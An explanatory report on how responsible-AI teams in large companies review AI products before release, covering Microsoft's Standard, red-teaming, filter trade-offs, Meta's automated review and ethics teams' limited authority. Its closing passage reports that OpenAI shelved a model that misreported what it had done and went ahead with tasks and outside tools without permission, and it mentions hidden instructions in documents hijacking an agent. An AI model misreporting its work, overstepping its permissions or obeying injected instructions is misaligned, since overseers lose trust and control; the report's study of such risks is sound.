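# Responsible-AI teams inside large companies: what they can and cannot do once products ship

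## What responsible-AI teams are and what evidence exists about them

A responsible-AI team is a group inside a company that mainly works to identify, measure and reduce harms from the company's AI products. For example, a credit algorithm may offer women smaller credit lines than men, or a vulnerable user may come to depend emotionally on a chatbot. By 2021 Google, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook, Salesforce and Sony all had such groups, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Companies call them "AI ethics", "ethical AI" or "responsible AI" teams, and staff them with engineers, social scientists, lawyers and designers. A responsible-AI team seldom owns a product, so it does most of its work on products controlled by product teams, the managers and engineers responsible for a product's revenue and release date.

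Responsible-AI teams have fairly concrete daily tasks. Salesforce opened an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018. Kathy Baxter, who leads the company's AI ethics work, told VentureBeat that the office sets the company's red lines, works through particular uses with product teams and customers, and explains its thinking to governments and the public. A smaller group inside the office does research and tries to remove bias from models. Its members ask product teams where the training data will come from, which biases they already know about, and whether the product should exist. Sony started with two groups in 2021. One is made up of researchers who work on fairness and transparency, and the other is a headquarters office to which business units must submit information about the AI products they are building.

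At Microsoft, responsible-AI work involves far more people than one team. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes an Office of Responsible AI, an internal rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard, and a network of "champions" in the product groups who help colleagues apply it. A council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversees the programme. A separate AI Red Team deliberately tries to make systems behave harmfully to find their weaknesses, and it ran more than 100 such operations in 2025. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release. These counts don't measure how many products changed as a result.

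### Neighbouring groups

Several other departments handle parts of the same problem. Lawyers ask whether a product breaks the law or exposes the company to a claim. A responsible-AI team also has to deal with harms that the law doesn't cover or covers only vaguely. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with ethics workers at technology companies. One worker recalled engineers asking whether a model needed to score 80 or 85 per cent on a fairness test. Often no legal standard existed, and the answer depended on what fairness meant for that model.

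Privacy staff look after personal data, and their work is the hardest to separate from that of a responsible-AI team. IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, reports in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* that 68 per cent of these specialists have taken on AI governance duties. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analysed 1,143 American job advertisements for privacy work and found AI-related language in 51 per cent of them, spread across compliance, legal and governance jobs rather than forming a separate occupation. This is partly because of how companies staff the work. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, they first assign existing employees and only later hire senior managers for it, and newer programmes often pick managers with a background in privacy or a similar field.

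TSPA's *What We Do* defines trust-and-safety staff as the people who develop and enforce the rules for acceptable behaviour and content online. They mostly deal with what users do on a platform, while a responsible-AI team deals with what the company's own system does. Generative AI has made this distinction less clear because the system now produces the content. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed did their ethics work in trust-and-safety teams.

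A frontier-safety team tests the most capable models for severe risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Microsoft has a separate policy for these risks, the Frontier Governance Framework, first published in February 2025. Frontier-safety teams often have their own staff and methods, and most of their work falls outside the subject of ordinary product harms, except where their findings affect a release decision. Safety standards can affect that decision. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

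Because the boundaries are blurred, not all studies of "responsible AI practitioners" are studies of responsible-AI teams. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to 26 interviewees, including six product managers, four engineers, three lawyers and two people in human resources. More than half of the 26 worked on the subject alone.

### From principles to paid roles

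Around 2018, large technology companies came under pressure and began to publish AI principles, which were short lists of values like fairness, transparency and accountability. Ali and colleagues link the growth of the field to the "techlash", the collapse of public trust that followed the Cambridge Analytica affair and brought executives before the US Congress. The principles were easy to write but gave engineers little to act on. Some companies then turned them into internal rules, as Microsoft did in 2019 with the first version of its Responsible AI Standard.

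Paid jobs came more slowly. In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations. Fifteen had an official role in responsible AI, and the other 11 volunteered on top of their ordinary jobs. In several cases the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already on their way to deployment. Some of those volunteers risked their careers to do so. By 2022 the work looked enough like an occupation that *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon) catalogued its roles, responsibilities and skills for educators.

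A company can create such roles and change very little. Sociologists use the term decoupling for this gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does. Ali and colleagues describe two forms of it. Staff may ignore the policy in their daily work, or they may follow it faithfully while it does little for the outcome it was supposed to improve. In one example of decoupling, a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva, had never consulted its fairness team. When Ali asked whether he had, he bristled and said that he had never needed to, because each team had its own standards and launches went through review. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including Siva's own part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

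Ethics washing is the use of ethical commitments or teams to improve a company's image without changing its conduct. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical-AI group, told VentureBeat that companies can too easily point to an independent ethics team as proof that they care, and then not act on its work internally. VentureBeat reported that Google fired her after she refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models.

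Decoupling and ethics washing overlap, but ethics washing is much harder to establish. An interviewer can document decoupling by comparing a company's policy with what its staff describe. Ethics washing is also a charge about motive, and few executives will volunteer their motives. A gap between policy and practice can also open without any wish to deceive. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) trace some of it to uncertainty, limited resources and unclear responsibility. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) add that insiders at a bureaucratic company that tracks outcomes poorly may themselves believe that the new structures work.

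### What the research covers

The fullest survey of the evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), which covers 161 peer-reviewed empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Deng, Balayn and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer-science and general databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only studies that collected evidence from people who work on AI in industry. The field is young, and the number of papers they found rose from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024.

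The research also relies heavily on interviews, which 106 of the 161 studies used, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing practitioners in their normal work setting, and two used controlled experiments.

Deng and colleagues report progress since the studies of 2019 to 2022, in which many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked about it. Fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats demographic groups differently, often began then with a chance discovery or an informal conversation at work. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised engineers, designers and policy analysts, and in-house procedures for fairness testing. Practitioners in these studies already use software toolkits that earlier participants had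 often never heard of. For some, documenting a model's performance well now counts towards their own performance targets.

More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest studies to those of 2025, say that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams working within timetables and budgets that others set. Participants in a 2024 study by Lancaster and colleagues, for instance, said that lack of time had limited them to surface-level checks for bias. Leaders frequently resist responsible-AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. These problems are worse at start-ups, so large companies with dedicated teams are well resourced compared with others in this literature.

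A company can hire a fairness specialist and adopt a checklist, but still give the specialist only a week to work before launch. Deng and colleagues worry about this. They cite legal scholarship on American personnel departments, which responded to anti-discrimination law by creating procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even where the underlying practices stayed the same. They suspect that something similar may already be happening in responsible AI.

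The growth of specialised roles and routine testing is easier to believe than the growth in awareness, because job titles, toolkits and company rulebooks provide evidence beyond the interviews. The evidence for growing awareness relies more on self-report, and mostly on comparing earlier and later studies of different people at different firms. Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Counting the papers that mention the low priority of this work does not measure how bad the problem is or whether it is getting worse, and researchers who ask about obstacles will hear about them. But so many separate groups have reported the problem over six years that a few disgruntled interviewees are unlikely to explain it.

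### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews can show how a product manager reacted to a recommendation, which arguments a team tried, and who had to agree before anything changed. They record one side's recollections of a negotiation, but they are often the only source on events that a company publishes little about. The people who agree to talk are also an unusual sample. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain 25 interviews. Many declined, citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who accepted refused to be recorded. Only four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, so the literature contains far more accounts from people like Gebru than from people like Siva. It is unclear in which direction this skews the results. People devoted to the work may overstate the resistance they meet, while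 those who still depend on the company for a salary may understate it.

Interviews cannot show how much harm a team prevented. That requires measuring the product itself, either by comparing error rates for different groups of users before and after a mitigation (a change that makes a harm rarer or less severe) or by comparing similar products with and without a review. Such work is rare in the 161 studies, partly because Deng and colleagues excluded case studies without human participants and papers that evaluate a tool or an algorithm without studying the people who use it. Their review will therefore have missed some measurements of products. It is good evidence about how practitioners experience the work, but weak evidence for or against any effect on users.

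The studies also draw mostly on Western participants. By the review's main count, 130 of the studies (80 per cent) include participants from the United States, 62 from the United Kingdom or Europe, and nine from Asia. A later passage gives the American share as 38 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the main count, but Western participants dominate on either figure. This matters because law and custom shape participants' answers. European practitioners, for example, often attribute their awareness of the subject to EU data-protection law.

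Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that met their own criteria for inclusion. They know the field well, but they are also judging an industry that employs most of them and research they helped produce. The finding on low priority is somewhat more credible coming from them because it reflects badly on companies like Microsoft. The account of progress suits such companies better, so it deserves closer scrutiny, particularly where it relies on what practitioners said about their own employers.

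The largest gap in the evidence concerns generative AI products, which now matter most. Most of the 161 studies deal with older predictive systems, such as models that score or classify people. Deng and colleagues say they do not know whether the findings carry over to generative AI, and they call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, whose internal workings researchers have barely examined. Newer work has begun to fill this gap. Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers who use generative AI or build it into products, and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles. A large technology company in California circulated the call for interviewees to its own employees and partners, with a promise that it would not see the data.

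## How a product is reviewed before release

A release review is the set of checks a product must go through before a company offers it to users. The public knows about the formal steps mainly from the companies' own documents. The fullest public example is the second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft (2022) released with only internal links and examples removed. The company has since restructured the Standard, and its 2026 transparency report summarises the new version without listing every requirement. The 2022 text is still the best guide to how the steps fit together, although some details may be out of date.

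A product team first registers its project, and staff or software sort it by risk. The team then writes an impact assessment, testers measure the harms it lists, and the team adds mitigations. Most products go through assessment, testing and mitigation several times. Reviewers approve the release, often with conditions, and disputes go to a more senior body.

### Registration and sorting by risk

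At Microsoft, product teams answer a few factual questions about their project, and software sends them the requirements that match its level of risk. Microsoft says this helps non-specialists understand what they are dealing with and keeps the work proportionate to the launch. It has also added quality checks on this sorting, which matter because a wrong answer can leave a risky product with requirements that are too light.

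The number of cases is one reason to automate this step. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counted more than 1,300 generative-AI cases in 2024. The nearly 2,500 cases in the year to June 2026 average about 48 a week.

Registration often comes too late. Under the 2022 Standard, a team should complete its impact assessment while it is still defining the product, and get the necessary approvals before development starts. Reviewers who first hear of a feature a week before launch can still ask for a filter or a warning, but they can't realistically ask for different training data. The interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at American technology companies, suggest that this happens because many companies had never settled when ethics staff should join a project. The staff relied on informal relationships instead. An ethics team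 that works this way hears early about the products of people it knows.

Some projects need closer attention than the standard requirements provide. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission published by the OECD, distinguishes restricted uses, on which the Office of Responsible AI places specific limits, from sensitive uses, which teams must report to that office. A use is sensitive if it could foreseeably do any of the following:

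- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as software that prioritises access to healthcare might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty workplace safety alarm might;
- undermine human rights, as camera systems in public spaces might.

Microsoft has handled over 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, more than 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 per cent of the recent cases involved agents (software that carries out tasks with some autonomy), and nearly 30 per cent involved systems built for a particular customer.

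Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an older version of the process, in which a champion in the product groups gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looked for earlier decisions on similar systems. If there was no precedent, or the case needed more expertise, the champion took it to a working group of the company's AI ethics committee. By 2025 a dedicated team of engineers, lawyers, social scientists and others was advising product teams directly and could consult a wider panel on hard questions. The review produces a list of requirements, which often go beyond the Standard.

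### Impact assessment

The product team writes the impact assessment, and named reviewers approve it. Microsoft's guide to the form covers the people the system affects, the possible benefits and harms for each group, fairness, the role of humans and the complexity of the setting. Under the 2022 Standard, the team must also list predictable failures, including false alarms and missed cases, and describe whom they would hurt. After approval, the team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

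An early assessment can change a product's design. Copilot Health, which Microsoft released to some American adults in May 2026, answers health questions using a person's records and data from wearable devices. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI worried that users would leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. So the team designed the product to ask follow-up questions.

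Missing documentation is a likely weakness of this step. Under the 2022 Standard, teams are supposed to evaluate their training data, but many features now run on a model that another company trained. For example, Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Microsoft's assistant, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The product team for such a feature can describe its own instructions and filters in detail but may know little about the data used to train the model.

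Decoupling can happen in product review too, because a team can complete the form and change nothing. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, ethics staff said they found it hard to communicate speculative harms, and most harms are speculative before launch. The paper cites the scholar Ari Waldman's finding that extensive documentation in corporate privacy departments gave only weak protection.

### Measurement and red-teaming

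Testing is supposed to measure the harms identified in the assessment so that reviewers can compare the results with a threshold. Microsoft's 2022 Standard calls these thresholds "Responsible Release Criteria" and requires the product team to write them down. For fairness, the criteria include a minimum level of performance for every demographic group and a maximum gap between groups. A speech-recognition team might require 90 per cent accuracy for every accent it tests and a gap of no more than three percentage points. The Standard does not specify these figures, so a lot depends on whether reviewers challenge a lenient threshold.

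The 2022 Standard requires an evaluation of outputs that stereotype or demean people but sets no release criteria for them. Microsoft acknowledged that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced. This is a significant gap for generative AI, since a system that writes text or draws people can produce such outputs repeatedly.

Red-teamers look for failures that existing test sets don't cover. For Copilot Voice, internal and external red teams attacked both the underlying model and the finished application, with and without its safeguards. The product team turned their findings into partly automated tests, and human labellers checked the automated verdicts. To reduce the risk of the system mimicking a real person's voice, the team added a mechanism that blocks output that departs too far from the available voices.

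Testers need access to something close to the system that users will get. In Microsoft's tests of Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech, the model inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or region of origin, from a speaker's voice in 27 per cent of test prompts. The rate fell to 0.4 per cent when the team added a system message (a standing instruction that accompanies every request) telling the model not to do this. A red team with access only to the model without the message would have badly overestimated the risk in a product that includes it. But Microsoft also released the model openly, and a developer who leaves the message out should expect a rate closer to 27 per cent.

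Sample size limits what tests can show about rare harms. Before releasing its image generator MAI-Image-2, Microsoft reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful, but it doesn't give the exact figure. Even if testers found no harmful images in a random sample of 2,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15 per cent (by a rule of thumb, three divided by the sample size). At that rate, a system generating a million images a day would produce 1,500 harmful ones daily.

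Automated testing covers far more cases, but its results can be wrong. Microsoft reports that its researchers found significant problems with common red-teaming metrics and with using one AI system to judge another, and that these methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. General-purpose tests may also miss what matters in a particular product. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners still lack tools that fit their applications and work routines. Microsoft's image team built a product-specific testing platform after its first model and used it for the second.

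### Choosing mitigations

The product team usually builds the mitigations because it controls the code. The responsible-AI team recommends them or, in a sensitive-use review, can require them. Smart Impression, a Microsoft tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports, went through such a review. The main worry was that a draft would mention findings that weren't in the report. The tool is therefore off by default, and no draft can enter a patient's record until a radiologist has approved it. More than 100 radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of the later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. These rates suggest that the tool is useful, but they are weaker evidence that it is accurate, since a busy radiologist may approve a draft that contains a mistake.

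Many mitigations also make the product worse for some legitimate users. While testing MAI-Image-1, Microsoft's team noticed that a harmless request, such as people jumping on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children the user hadn't asked for. The team made the child-safety filter more sensitive because the possible harm was so serious, knowing that the filter would wrongly block some requests.

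A hypothetical example shows the trade-off in filtering harmful requests. A feature receives 10 million requests a day, and 0.02 per cent of them, or 2,000, seek harmful output. A filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests, or 1,800, but wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the legitimate ones, or about 50,000.

| Requests per day | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
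| Legitimate | 49,990 | 9,948,010 | 9,998,000 |
| All | 51,790 | 9,948,210 | 10,000,000 |

Only 1,800 of the filter's 51,790 blocks are correct, or about 3.5 per cent. The filter wrongly blocks just one legitimate request in 200, but there are about 5,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one, so wrong blocks far outnumber correct ones.

The responsible-AI team will probably start from the top row. The filter cuts the number of harmful requests that get through from 730,000 a year to 73,000. The product team will probably start from the blocked column, where about 50,000 harmless requests a day are blocked by mistake, 28 for every harmful request stopped. The product team will also hear about those mistakes, because annoyed users complain or leave, whereas the harms that the filter prevents don't appear in usage data.

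Both teams have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about how many wrong refusals are worth accepting to stop one harmful request. The answer depends on the harm. Most people would accept 28 wrong refusals to prevent one sexual image of a child, but few would do so to prevent one rude joke. The averages also don't account for repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 90 per cent chance of being caught, a person who tries ten phrasings of a request has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Nor do the averages show whether wrong refusals fall mostly on particular people, such as those asking about sexual health.

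Sometimes a better design narrows the disagreement. Suppose a slower, more accurate model rechecks only the 51,790 blocked requests and judges 95 per cent of both the harmful and the harmless ones correctly. Wrong blocks fall from about 50,000 to 2,500, while harmful requests that get through rise from 200 to 290. About 41 per cent of the remaining blocks are now correct. The product team has to pay for the second model, and the responsible-AI team has to accept 90 more harmful requests a day. Real filters tend to misjudge the same ambiguous requests, so the gain would probably be smaller.

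### Sign-off and escalation

A release is not supposed to go ahead without sign-off, which is recorded approval by a named person or body. The product team gives the reviewers its test results, mitigations and user documentation. The reviewers can approve the release as it stands, approve it with conditions, or ask for more work.

A product that misses a threshold can still be released under Microsoft's 2022 Standard. In the section on human oversight, a team that misses a criterion must agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage the gap until the team can close it. If the system can't meet its reliability criteria, the team must reconsider what the product is for. If the system works less well for one demographic group, the team must try to improve it, tell customers about any remaining gap, and record any justifiable reasons for that gap, such as background noise.

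There is a good case for this flexibility, because few AI systems pass every test and a narrower use or an honest warning may deal with the problem. But a plan to fix something later is easy to sign when a launch date is close, and it achieves little if nobody checks on it. Conditions that must be met before launch are less likely to be neglected. The 2022 Standard, for instance, requires a rollback plan that states how long it would take to withdraw the whole system or switch off a feature.

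Staged release is another common condition. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for office workers, to early-access users in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Microsoft's sensitive-use reviewers had identified a risk that hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack the agent. The product team made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission, and used the early-access stage to see whether the safeguards worked.

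Under the 2022 Standard, when a product team and its reviewers can't agree, the issue goes to the Office of Responsible AI. If a sensitive use needs stricter quality controls and the system fails them, that office reviews the results and decides how to proceed. This process relies on someone being willing to escalate a dispute with colleagues before the launch date. The staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* described conflicts with product teams over features and timing, and said that they lacked authority over the product. The outcome may therefore depend more on the rank of the people who escalate than on the written process.

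### What outsiders can check

Google describes a similar sequence of testing, mitigation, expert review and monitoring, but it separates models from the products built on them. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Applications go through the company's launch software, central risk reviews by experts, and other forums for particular kinds of application. Google's description doesn't cover who sits on these bodies or how they settle disagreements, so a case is harder to follow through Google's process than through Microsoft's.

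Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, while Microsoft's AI Red Team completed more than 100 operations. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one "operation" may involve far more work than one "exercise".

Google published a report on how it tested its Gemini 3 model for severe risks and why it considered the model safe to deploy. It gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside firms, including Apollo Research. This is better evidence than a company's general assurance because outsiders have examined the system. But the evidence concerns the model, and a product can be badly designed even if the model it uses is harmless.

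In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot gained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. An independent body had to confirm that Microsoft had a suitable framework for managing risk and was applying it. Certification doesn't establish that any particular launch decision was right. Microsoft says it was a key contributor to the standard.

Outsiders can read the 2022 Standard, see when a product moves from preview to general release, and test the public version themselves, but they can't see most of what happened in between. Microsoft doesn't say how many launches its reviewers refused or delayed, and it chose the case studies in its report. Three years earlier, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* noted in May 2023, the company said it had declined to build and deploy some applications.

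The rate at which reviewers refuse to approve products would be useful but easy to misread. A low rate could mean that reviewers approve everything, or that teams fix problems early because they expect a strict review. Outsiders would learn much more from figures on how often a review changed a product and how serious the problem was.

### Meta's move to automated review

Meta has automated more of the review itself than Microsoft has. Until 2025, human reviewers did almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews ("integrity" covers problems such as violent content and falsehoods), and product teams couldn't send an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it. In February 2025, according to EMARKETER, the news site The Information reported that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

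In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal company documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself would verify that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

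Meta said in its defence that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The documents cast some doubt on the first claim, because they show that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Users in the European Union may see less change, because Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU.

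Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic to automation. She thought it could remove duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with human checks on it.

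Meta went ahead with the change. In IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, a Meta representative defended it as a natural use of the company's technical skill, and the article explains that people handle issues the automated review flags or doesn't cover. Job cuts followed in October 2025. Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) reported the company's explanation that technology could now handle routine processes. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the New York Times, put the number at over 100, most of whom had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. The cuts were small compared with the 3,000 people who, according to an older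 edition of Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, worked mainly on privacy, but they mostly affected reviewers.

By March 2026, Meta (2026) was describing a company-wide Risk Review programme "with AI at its core", which covers safety and security as well as privacy. Its tasks include pre-filling parts of documents, finding applicable legal requirements and flagging risks early in development, according to Digital Watch's *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta*. Meta says the programme identifies risks sooner, applies safeguards more consistently and delivers "dramatically better outcomes".

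Software that is always available could plausibly reduce two of the most common failures in a release review, late notice and missing paperwork. It is less likely to help with risks that the product team never thought to mention, and sceptical human reviewers are most useful for finding those. At Meta, the answers to the questionnaire usually lead straight to a decision. Microsoft also starts with a questionnaire, but it uses the answers to determine which requirements apply, and experts still advise on generative-AI releases. Meta could test the claim of better outcomes by giving the same sample of projects to the software and to experienced reviewers, and publishing how many serious risks each of them missed.

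## Who decides whether the product ships

When a responsible-AI team wants a change and the product team doesn't, the product team or an executive above it usually makes the final decision, at least in the disputes researchers have documented. A company can require sign-off for every release and still leave it unclear who settles these disputes. Responsible-AI teams have some power over releases, but how much varies a lot between companies.

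### Four degrees of authority

A responsible-AI team may be able to advise the product team, set conditions on a release, delay it until someone senior has considered an objection, or veto it. These powers are easiest to tell apart when the two teams disagree, for example when the responsible-AI team finds, a week before launch, that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice, and the product manager wants to launch anyway.

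| Power | What happens to the chatbot | Evidence that a team has this power |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The product manager reads the finding and can launch without changes | The team tested the product before launch, and the people deciding received its results |
| Set conditions | The chatbot launches only with the safeguard that the team asked for | Product teams have made changes they opposed, and someone checked those changes before launch |
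| Delay pending escalation | The launch waits until a named executive settles the dispute | A launch date moved after an objection, and a record shows who settled it |
| Veto | The chatbot doesn't launch unless the team withdraws its objection | A refusal held even though the product manager and senior executives wanted to launch |

A written rule doesn't prove that a team has any of these powers, because executives may override it and staff may never invoke it. A cancelled launch doesn't prove that the team has a veto either, because the chief executive may also have had doubts about the product and been persuaded by the team's advice. A team may also have a veto without any refusals on record, so a researcher should ask product managers what they changed before the review.

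The share of recommendations that product teams accept is also hard to interpret. Ethics staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* sometimes scaled back their requests because they expected resistance. A team can therefore have a high acceptance rate because it asks only for minor changes, such as warning labels.

### What ethics staff reported in 2023

*Minimum Viable Ethics* has the most detailed account of how these disputes end. It draws on 26 video interviews that Ahlawat conducted between February and July 2023, when companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products. The interviewees had worked on AI ethics within the previous three years at a total of eight companies, five that mainly served businesses and three social media companies. Eighteen came from companies with at least 80,000 employees. The sample included ten product or project managers, nine engineers and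 four researchers. Five of the 26 were contractors or volunteers.

The study didn't recruit legal or policy staff, and everyone in it worked on ethics, so the product teams' side of each dispute is missing. One interviewee thought a single lawyer who called a change a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. If so, the study left out the people closest to having a veto.

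Its central finding is that ethics staff had far more control over identifying and measuring problems than over mitigating them. An engineer can usually add a fairness score to a dashboard without removing a feature or moving a launch date, whereas a mitigation often requires one or the other. One ethics team had a fairness metric built into its company's A/B testing platform, which compares versions of a product on real users. An interviewee said it was much harder to get people to act on the metric than to get it included. Many interviewees could describe their measurements at length but admitted they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions.

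In one case, an applied scientist joined an ethics team's work on a major launch that was three months away and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The scientist could test the product and report problems, but the team could only advise, and the launch didn't depend on the results.

The same scientist described a dispute over a generative-AI product. The ethics team feared misuse of one feature and wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused any limits because the feature was exciting and would help sell the product. After some negotiation, the product team kept the feature as it was but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

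Some companies also released generative-AI products with faults that their staff had already found. Interviewees said that colleagues had given the fixes for certain problems low priority, and that these problems then dominated the news after release. Better testing would not have prevented these failures, because testing had already identified the faults. In some cases the product and ethics teams had different goals. In others, people argued that some risk was acceptable and that the company needed to see how the public used the product.

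These accounts come from very few people. The paper identifies its interviewees by number, which shows that one applied scientist supplied the launch story, the feature dispute and one of the two accounts of known faults. The finding that measurement is easier to control than mitigation has much broader support. The researchers cite 12 of the 26 interviewees as saying they knew little about product teams' final decisions.

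Some teams had more than an advisory role. At companies with mature procedures, named people approved each stage of a release, and senior leaders read the documentation closely enough to ask whether a product team had cherry-picked its data. The product team had to make essential changes before release and could leave others until later. Ethics staff could in effect set conditions on a release, but they had to negotiate which changes were essential and often agreed to spread the fixes over several releases. Sympathetic executives sometimes pushed a mitigation through against product leaders' wishes. An ethics team that relies on such an executive may lose its influence when that person leaves.

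Short timetables weakened ethics teams even when nobody openly refused a request. Product teams typically had goals two weeks to three months away, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. One engineer noticed that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end of development, so the engineer focused on mitigations that were still possible by then. Another interviewee said that product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret. Rushed fixes could also break other systems, as happened when one company introduced a company-wide blocklist (a list of forbidden terms) before public demonstrations of some major products.

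Ethics teams also had trouble getting access to the products they were supposed to test. The applied scientist's team had no programming interface that matched what users would experience, so it had to write scripts to collect the product's outputs. Other interviewees found models that nobody fully understood, because the documentation was incomplete and the original developers had left. Measurement was the part of the work that ethics teams controlled best, but even that depended on help from product teams that had little reason to give it.

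### How this compares with other studies

Two other research groups had already heard similar complaints. In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues found that companies had weak decision-making structures with little accountability and chose responsible-AI projects haphazardly, often in reaction to events. Many of their interviewees were volunteers, so their lack of authority isn't surprising.

The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed for a study published in 2023 mostly found their coworkers agreeable. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, said people generally told her they were happy to help. But a willing product team may still refuse to delay its launch, and interventions that would have stalled a release or taken too long were unlikely to be adopted.

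Incentives explain much of this. Companies rewarded staff for meeting targets tied to frequent new products and financial gain, while ethics workers struggled to quantify what they had achieved. Ethics workers also had no formal authority, so they had to rely on persuasion, and those who spoke out about potential harms took a considerable personal risk. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor with a single ignored recommendation could truthfully give that answer, so the survey doesn't show that most recommendations fail.

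By 2023, some companies had made optional checks compulsory. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics*, formal release procedures strengthened ethics teams in negotiations. Product teams still owned the product, though, and usually made the final decision. The three studies give similar accounts of late consultation, poor incentives and lack of authority.

All three are now history, and later research covers only part of the same ground. Deng and colleagues' review shows that low priority was still a problem in 2025, and Smith and colleagues found that unclear responsibility also persisted. But the priority a company gives a team, including its size and funding, doesn't necessarily determine whether the team can hold up a release or only advise. Evidence about formal authority since 2023 comes more from company rules and individual decisions than from research. Meta's move to automated risk review,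 for example, took some decisions away from human reviewers.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent counterexample, because safety concerns stopped a major launch a few weeks before it was due. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

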